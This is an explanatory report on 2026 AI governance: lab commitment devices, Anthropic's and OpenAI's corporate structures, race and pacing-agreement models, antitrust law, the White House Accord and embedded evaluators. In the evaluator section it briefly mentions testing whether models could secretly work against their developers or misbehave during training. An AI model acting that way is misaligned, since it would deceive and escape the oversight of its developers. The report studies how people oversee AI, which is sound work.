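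This is strong evidence that lenient auditing can be fixed, but the experiment combined several changes, so we can't tell how much random assignment or pooled payment would achieve alone. Copying these changes for AI would be harder. Few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer, and some may hope to work for one later, which pooled fees would not change. Developers would also have to reveal their secrets to an auditor they had not chosen.

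The repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy for AI. A second team can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but there is no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk from AI. A second team could still rerun a sample of a developer's safety tests and check whether the first auditor reported the results honestly. That would catch an auditor who lied or skipped the work, but both teams could honestly pass a dangerous model if the tests were poor.

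## Can a company bind itself?

Auditors and regulators constrain a company from outside. A company can also try to limit its own future choices by writing a promise into its charter, ownership structure or contracts. If rivals believed the promise, it could solve an assurance game, in which each developer would be careful if it trusted the others to be careful too.

Companies tend to promise restraint early, when it costs them little. Suppose a start-up pledges to stop work for three months if its safeguards fall behind. Stopping would cost it $5 million, and the pledge attracts researchers and goodwill worth $50 million. Some years later, a three-month stop would cost $10 billion, while breaking the promise would cost $1 billion in lost reputation. The company would then gain $9 billion by breaking its word, even if its founders were sincere when they made the pledge. Dropping out of the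 race also costs a company more if it is more likely to win. If the prize is $100 billion, dropping out costs $5 billion on average for a company with a 5% chance of winning and $40 billion for one with a 40% chance.

A commitment device has to survive that change. Outsiders must be able to see whether the company is keeping its promise, and the promise must be hard for the company to cancel. Someone must also have the power to enforce it and be willing to do so even when enforcement is expensive. However, a promise nobody can cancel still binds the company if it turns out to be a mistake.

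### OpenAI's cap, charter and board

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would get the rest. OpenAI explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it wanted the cap to reduce the temptation to chase unlimited profit and release something catastrophically dangerous. But someone who invested $10 million could still make $1 billion. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, which is when investors would most want to remove it.

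In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help, and in a close race it would have a strong incentive to decide that the rival wasn't. The charter gave outsiders no clear way to enforce the promise. OpenAI left the promise out of a new set of principles in April 2026, according to Euronews (2026), although the charter was still on its website in June.

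The non-profit's board had a much stronger power, which was to dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Within days, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, had offered to hire them. Altman was back in less than a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

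The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but the company depended on employees who could quit. Many of them were expecting to sell shares soon at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors couldn't make these employees accept the dismissal, and insisting on it might have destroyed the company.

The episode is an imperfect test of a safety promise. A law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not driven their decision. The directors also gave staff very little explanation, and a fuller one might have kept more people on their side.

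OpenAI removed the profit cap in October 2025, when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The directors of such a company must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Investors received ordinary shares, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26%. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, let the plan proceed on several conditions. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can halt a release. On safety questions, the directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests.

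OpenAI therefore gave up its cap on investors' returns but accepted conditions that state officials can enforce. Those conditions may matter more than the cap did, if the Foundation is willing to use its powers. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and most of its wealth was its stake in the company, so a long pause in development would cost it a lot of money.

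OpenAI also shortened its mission statement, removing the mention of safety in the 2024 version (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links this to the restructuring. The new wording probably matters less than the change in ownership, because neither the old nor the new statement is precise enough to settle whether OpenAI should release a particular model.

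### Who can overrule Anthropic's founders?

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form lets directors consider the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit with the public interest. Going public makes suing easier, because the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares in a private company, but in a listed one, shares worth $2 million are enough. Courts still give directors a lot of room to decide what balance is fair.

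Anthropic therefore created a trust with five trustees and gave it power over the board. The company has five classes of shares, which International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes:

| Shares | Who holds them | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | Public investors, founders and staff | 49.9% on most matters | Yes |
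| Class F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| Class T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| Class E | Other employees | A few special matters | No |
| Class N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None on most matters | Yes |

The trustees' share pays them nothing if the company does well, so they have less reason than OpenAI's Foundation to fear the cost of a pause. They can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but they can replace directors who refuse to.

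Their majority is less secure than it looks. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust directly chooses three of the seven directors, and that other shareholders, most of whose votes belong to the founders, choose three more. The Trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, has to agree. If the Trust's three directors and the founders' three disagreed, the deciding vote would belong to someone that committee had accepted.

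The Trust's powers are also reversible. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) says that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, as a safeguard against trustees who behave badly. The majority required would grow over time. The blogger thezvi read the 2026 prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can still overrule the Trust. He also thinks the trustees are better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety.

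If fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special shares held by founders and employees disappear. This would make the Trust much stronger, but Anthropic may already have made its most dangerous decisions.

This structure protects Anthropic from investors who want quicker profits much better than it protects the public from founders who decide they have to race. The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Each held about 243 million shares at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offering price, those shares were worth about $20 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which leaves each with about $4 billion of personal interest in the share price, though a founder with ambitious plans for the donations may care just as much about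 the other $16 billion.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's best-known promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, the company would have to pause.

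Anthropic says the policy worked for a while. The company built better filters to block requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, and put the stricter safeguards into use in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

The rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they didn't. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but didn't prove that it was high. Laboratory trials with volunteers could have given better evidence, but more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might be unable to provide some future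 safeguards alone. For example, stopping the most capable states from stealing a model would probably require help from national security agencies.

The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mainly argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promised to follow some of the recommendations for the industry if it could be confident that its rivals were following them too. According to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

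Anthropic has replaced the old limits with published safety goals, and it grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. These measures let outsiders see more of what Anthropic does, but they don't make it harder for the company to change course. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the rewrite as basically giving up on hard commitments in favour of arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable. In a comment on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalls employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the old policy was binding.

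Race models only partly support Anthropic's argument. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint makes catastrophe less likely even after its rivals react, though the model leaves out the influence and research opportunities that Anthropic fears losing. The argument is stronger for a company that really is much more careful than its rivals, but nearly every developer can believe that about itself.

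Anthropic said it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it stopped while less careful rivals carried on. It therefore withdrew the promise before having to bear the full consequences of keeping it. Perhaps it had learned that the policy was unworkable, or perhaps keeping the promise would have meant giving up too much. Outsiders can't easily tell which, and the old policy let Anthropic make the change for either reason without their agreement.

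Anthropic could still pause after dropping the pledge, and it halted some of its work later that year. But rivals can't rely on a pause that the company decides on case by case.

### Promising to share the winnings

A company can also sign a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. The clause commits it to donating a large share of any extreme profits from AI. The share could be zero on ordinary profits, so signing costs little if extreme profits never come.

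Bova and colleagues added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. In that model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity (*e*), which is how much a developer minds losing. Under the clause, the winner gives away a share *t* of the prize. The letter *d* measures how much less developers value donated money than money they keep, so at *d* = 0.2 a donated dollar is worth 80 cents to them.

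Under the clause, a safe win is worth 1 − *td*. If a rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − *td* − (1 − *t*)*e*. The donation is worth the same to a developer whoever makes it, so it drops out of the comparison, and the gap between winning and losing shrinks from *e* to (1 − *t*)*e*. Dividing this by the value of a safe win gives the new enmity:

(1 − *t*)*e* ÷ (1 − *td*)

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, *e* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2. If the winner has to donate half the prize, the gap between winning and losing falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Enmity falls to 0.28, and the leader can raise its safety from 0.40 to 0.72 before the runner-up wants to overtake. Other shares give these results:

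| Share donated | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65.2% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The leader does best by promising to donate about 65%, because a larger donation costs it money without making it any safer. In this example, it gains from some version of the clause as long as it values a donated dollar at more than about 29 cents. A leader that is already completely safe gains nothing by signing.

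Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that nobody has to go first. They call the clause highly credible because they find that developers rarely want to abandon it altogether when they learn who is ahead, though the leader may want to weaken it.

That conclusion covers the race but not what happens afterwards. Suppose the prize is $1 trillion and the winner owes 65.2% of it. Once the winner has won safely, it no longer needs its rivals to be cautious. Keeping the $652 billion is worth about $130 billion more to it than donating the money, and by then it may also be too powerful to sue. If the runner-up expects the winner to break the promise, it races as if there were no clause, and the leader's safety stays at 0.40.

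OpenAI's profit cap was a similar promise made by one company, and it lasted six years. A more reliable method is to donate shares before anyone wins, so the recipient already owns part of the prize. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. If both developers in the example donated 5%, the leader's safety would rise only from 0.40 to 0.42. If they donated 26%, the size of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in 2025, it would rise to 0.51. These gains assume that rivals value the recipient's work and that the recipient doesn't start pushing its own company to win.

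### Staff who can walk out

OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 that they could overpower a board. In principle, they could use the same power to enforce a safety promise. But shares give them a reason to protect the company's value. If a pause in development cut the share price by a fifth, an employee with $10 million in shares would lose $2 million.

Companies can also use shares to keep people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public, and said it had never taken anyone's shares this way.

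California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some employees better protection. Frontier developers may not punish staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can investigate, but not reports to journalists. It also excludes many engineers who might discover the same danger in their ordinary work. Employees can sue over retaliation, but a lawsuit would not compensate them for a fall in the value of their shares.

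The same law makes some company promises enforceable. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the framework binds the developer only until the developer changes it, which it can do as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic meets the framework requirement partly through a separate compliance document, so the state can't necessarily enforce everything in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

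### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and the founders up to a year. Until then, staff have an especially strong reason to avoid anything that might lower the price. Once they can sell, they will find it easier to leave or speak out, because less of their wealth will depend on the company.

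OpenAI has not yet listed. It announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed to go public, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026), but later postponed its plans. In early November its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company would be ready to list in 2027 but did not set a date, as Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году* reports.

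Public shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, so any pressure they apply will come mainly through the share price, which affects what staff earn and how cheaply the company can raise money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may pay less for the shares because of Anthropic's public-benefit duties. If so, promising caution could lower the share price even before the company acts on the promise.

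Anthropic's bills may restrict it more than its shareholders do. It has agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Before the listing it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. With the money it raised, it could cover the first year's bills about three times over even if it sold nothing, so it can afford a pause of several months. But it can pay the rest only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep providing money, and many of the contracts can't be cancelled. They act as a commitment device against restraint, because they make it expensive to slow down.

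On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him saying the new money strengthened the company's resolve. Listed companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors, so Anthropic's public statements about safety now carry more legal weight. But his promise includes no test or deadline that a court could easily apply. As thezvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic also made clear that, apart from admitting embedded evaluators, it would slow the frontier only if the rest of the industry did too.

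## Can rival developers agree to slow down together?

If a developer will slow down only when its rivals do, it needs an agreement with them. In a pacing agreement, developers or states limit how fast AI capabilities advance. Such an agreement would restrict competition on speed between AI developers, and it might also be illegal.

### How a promise with a penalty can work

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises to the two-developer race that Han and others had used to study regulation. In that race, with a 60% chance of a setback and unsafe developers moving 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, two safe developers each got 50 points a round and two unsafe ones each got 30. If only one was unsafe, it got 60 and its rival got nothing.

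Before the race, each developer can now promise to be safe throughout. The promise takes effect only if both make it. A developer that makes the promise and then cuts safety is slowed down as a penalty, while one that refuses to make it can cut safety without penalty.

Signing works because a developer can plan to be safe if its rival signs and unsafe if it doesn't, so it never ends up as the only careful one. A rival that refuses to sign then earns 30 points, because it has no careful developer to exploit. If both sign and keep their word, they earn 50 each.

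Agreements also cost something to reach and run. If the signatories pay this cost only once the agreement takes effect, the payoffs imply that it must be less than 20 points a round for each of them, the difference between 50 and 30. More generally, if *r* is the chance of a setback, the limit is

50 × (1 − 1.5 × (1 − *r*)).

This is zero when the risk is 33%, 5 points when it is 40% and about 31 points when it is 75%. Developers that think the danger is modest will therefore abandon an agreement if it brings much expense or legal trouble.

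The penalty must also be large enough. The same payoffs give these results when an outside body slows down a cheater whose partner is honest:

| Speed the cheater loses | Cheater's speed | Outcome | Cheater earns | Honest partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | Cheater wins | 60 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | Cheater wins | 48 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | Tie | 20 | 50 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | Honest partner wins | 0 | 100 |

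A penalty of 0.3 is too small to stop cheating from spreading, even though the cheater earns less than the 50 it would have earned by being honest. Its partner earns nothing, and developers in the model copy whoever does better. If half the signatories cheat, the cheaters average 36 points and the honest ones 25. At this level of risk, the penalty has to remove the cheater's whole speed advantage of 0.5. Han and colleagues tried penalties of 0.5 and 1 across a range of speeds and found that 0.5 worked less well where safety needed enforcing.

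The signatories can also punish each other, but punishing slows the punisher. If a punisher gives up 0.3 of its own speed to take 1.0 from the cheater, it still wins, with a speed of 0.7 against 0.5. If it has to give up 1.0, it stops and the cheater wins. Han and colleagues find that some cheaters survive when punishing slows the punisher this much. Signatories may also leave the punishing to other signatories. An outside enforcer, such as the European Union or the United Nations, avoids both problems.

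When the risk is below 33%, developers in the model don't sign the agreement and continue work that is worth the risk to them. Han and colleagues consider this the main advantage over punishing all unsafe work, because no regulator has to know the risk in advance. But like the earlier model, this one ignores harm to the public, so it doesn't account for the possibility that developers might refuse to sign an agreement that everyone else badly needs.

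The model also assumes that signatories always detect cheating, and it has no third developer that could overtake them. A real agreement therefore works only if others can detect cheating, cheaters lose at least as much as they gain, and outsiders cannot take advantage of the signatories' restraint.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. In automated AI development, AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems, which could make progress much faster. The employees wanted the ability to slow this down if necessary, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. They also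 acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, it proposes three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the federal supervisors who work inside large American banks. He committed Anthropic to this step whatever its rivals did. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits. Third, coordination would extend to undemocratic governments, with international inspections.

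The second step is the pacing agreement itself. It could include checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into software by itself at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer trained it further or released it. Alaga and Schuett had earlier proposed a similar scheme in *Coordinated pausing*, based on tests for dangerous capabilities. Amodei also suggested limits on training compute, the kinds of training run, and the use of AI to improve AI.

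These limits would fail in different ways. Checkpoints depend on tests that can detect when a model has become dangerous, and Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause partly because its tests couldn't do this. A limit on compute is easier to define, but a developer that finds more efficient methods can build a more capable model without exceeding the limit.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably on the day the essay appeared, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed three days later, implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump called the idea of AI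 taking over the world a "HOAX".

A company gives up little by publicly supporting a common slowdown. The supporters differed on how to begin. Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that companies could start giving the public confidence in their safety without waiting for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. He is probably right about evaluators, since each company can let them in on its own, but joint limits are much harder to arrange under existing law.

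IFP considers the word "pacing" too vague, and suggests a conditional version. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If research crossed that threshold, developers would get incentives to move chips and staff from it to serving customers and building new applications, making AI models safer, or strengthening society's defences against what the models can do. Progress might still be much faster than it is today.

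An agreement to slow down only if research crosses a set threshold could appeal to people who disagree about the future. If slowing down would cost a developer $10 billion, and the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that research will cross the threshold, its expected cost is $0.5 billion, so it might agree. IFP finds evidence that AI companies are automating more of their research, but is unsure how much this will speed up progress. Tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

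Like the windfall clause, the agreement would have the weakness of being cheap to sign but expensive to keep. If research crosses the threshold, the developer faces the full $10 billion cost and will be tempted to argue that the threshold was set in the wrong place.

### Why slowing down together may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge many agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they automatically condemn some kinds, including price-fixing and agreements between competitors that do nothing except limit output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court treats as automatically illegal.

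An agreement between rival developers to slow down could easily harm their customers. If three bakeries agree to bake less bread, their customers have less to choose from and probably pay more. If three AI companies agree to improve their models more slowly, even with good intentions, their customers wait longer for better models, and each company can spend less without fear of losing customers to the other two.

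AI companies that blame competition for unsafe AI would be making an argument similar to one the Supreme Court has already rejected. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Court did not accept that competition itself was the danger.

The form of an agreement therefore matters a great deal. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow development together with a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much easier to defend, but the companies would still be racing. IFP's version might fall between the two, because moving chips from research to customers would increase supply today but still slow innovation.

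Existing safe harbours give only partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research and production ventures. Companies that notify the government of such a venture can also avoid triple damages, which successful private plaintiffs normally receive in antitrust cases. These protections help companies that want to study safety together much more than companies that agree to do less research.

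Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the first lawsuit six days after Amodei's essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all such subscribers, claiming that the companies had made an illegal pact that would reduce the value of the subscriptions. According to Tom's Hardware, the plaintiffs recognise that safety may require slower development but call a collective slowdown a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility.

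Their evidence of a pact consists largely of public statements, and executives who praise the same idea have not obviously agreed to carry it out. If the companies did sign a pact, though, the risk would be serious. If it made each of 50 million subscriptions worth $2 a month less for a year, subscribers would lose $1.2 billion, and triple damages would be $3.6 billion. In Han and colleagues' model, this risk is part of the cost of agreeing, and it could deter developers that think the danger is only moderate.

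### Safety cooperation or a moat?

Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The effort attracted more attention after Amodei's essay, but in November antitrust experts were still debating whether Congress should create an exemption at all.

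AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term means building a barrier that protects a company from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) are equally suspicious and call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

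Whether an agreement protects the leading companies from competition depends on its terms. If every developer had to pass a safety certification costing $200 million, a company that earns $50 billion a year would spend 0.4% of its annual revenue on it, while one that earns $500 million would spend 40%, so the requirement would protect the larger company. A limit on the size of the largest training runs would constrain only the leaders, so smaller rivals could catch up. But even this limit might raise the leaders' profits, since they could all spend less on chips while charging the same prices.

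The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the views of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum, most of whom oppose a special exemption from antitrust law. One argues that a standards organisation could deal with safety under existing law, a view that supports the plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to set one up. Another warns that industries have a long history of using safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition.

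Their most common view is that the government should give guidance instead. Companies could describe a proposed agreement to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the agreement. They could also ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Either could come faster than a new law and would be easier to withdraw if the agreement turned out badly, but neither would stop customers from suing.

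One contributor objects that guidance should not let officials weigh safety against lost competition at all, partly because of the engineers' case. The contributor argues that officials who accepted safety as an excuse might have to accept many other social goals too. Another contributor thinks any explicit coordination needs an exemption or guidance.

The case for relying on existing law seems convincing for sharing test methods, reporting incidents and admitting evaluators, which don't require anyone to slow down. It is much weaker for joint limits on training, which come closest to what the law forbids. Companies that want those limits need either legal protection or a law that imposes them on everyone. One of the Chamber's experts prefers regulation because the leading developers have shown that they lack the right incentives. A legal duty would also remove most of the antitrust problem,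 since companies obeying the same law don't need to agree with each other.

### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (also called SpaceXAI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four layers of control:

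- Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, and prevents them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

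None of these layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so Gan expects that the Accord would not slow the race. The Accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, raised questions about enforcement before its release. President Biden had already arranged voluntary safety promises with similar companies in 2023.

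The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring points out that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and the White House's approval doesn't exempt them.

Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. It formally adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December its members met the companies and set the first deadlines, which CNA lists:

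| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The deadlines make the Accord easier to check, because outsiders can find out whether a company has hired an auditor. They will find it harder to judge whether the auditor is any good or whether the company's minimum standards are demanding. The deadlines did not make the Accord binding, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that still calls it "nonbinding".

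Existing law might provide a penalty in some cases. For example, the FTC could treat it as deceptive if a company advertised its compliance while secretly skipping the audit. But the penalty would be for misleading the public, so a company could probably avoid it by openly leaving the Accord.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have made the most progress on embedded evaluators, which overlap with the Accord's requirement for outside auditors. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much too early in development for such tests to catch it. An unreleased model can do harm inside the company that built it, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Apollo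 hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in making this argument, but the incident supports the argument.

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving METR, an outside evaluator, employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material.

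Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish, while those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. METR has the highest level. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started at the lowest level by reviewing the part of a risk report that deals with chemical and biological weapons. This system lets Anthropic try out an evaluator before trusting it with more access, but Anthropic also decides which evaluators move up a level.

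OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

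One condition is that Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that managers cancelled a safety test to meet a deadline. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this and no document records it, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

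The evaluators' independence is also a problem. Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the business they assess. But Accenture, another of its evaluators, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing against such commercial ties. Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and fix training, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

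These arrangements concern risks and safeguards, not speed. Embedded evaluators could still be very useful to a pacing agreement, because they could confirm that a company had kept to a limit without showing its rivals any details. This would protect trade secrets and should reduce the antitrust risk of competitors exchanging sensitive information. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, early reports of a rival's hidden progress allow two firms to keep pacing when the danger is moderate. To provide such reports, evaluators would need to see how much compute a company uses for training and how much of its research is done by AI systems, and report both on a schedule the company doesn't control.

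### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Can others see cheating? | Does cheating cost anything? | Does it bind outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise in Han and colleagues' model | Yes, by assumption | Yes, and a large enough penalty stops it | No; if either developer refuses, neither is bound |
| Embedded evaluators | Partly, within the access each company grants | Mainly bad publicity | No |
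| Joint limits between companies (Amodei's second step) | Only with checks on training | Not yet decided | Only companies in democratic countries would take part |
| IFP's conditional version | With difficulty, because it depends on how companies use their chips | Depends on the incentives policymakers choose | Only if governments apply it to everyone |
| White House Accord | Appointments are visible, but their quality is not | No set penalty | No |

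IFP's version is probably easier to defend in court than a joint limit on compute, but it would be harder to check. From the outside, a data centre running automated research can look much like one serving customers. IFP therefore recommends research into verification technology, including a data centre built so that outsiders can confirm what its chips are doing. Until such technology exists, checking the agreement would depend heavily on people inside the companies.

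None of the real arrangements has a penalty close to the one in Han and colleagues' model, which cancels all the speed a cheater gains. If a company gained three months by cheating, the penalty would have to set it back at least three months, for example through a ban on new training runs. A fine would have to be about $41 billion in the earlier example of a developer with $500 billion at stake.

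The companies can't easily impose such a penalty themselves. If several of them jointly refused to deal with a cheater, they would risk another antitrust case for organising a boycott. Rivals can punish each other in Han and colleagues' model, but the government would probably have to punish cheaters under an American pacing agreement.

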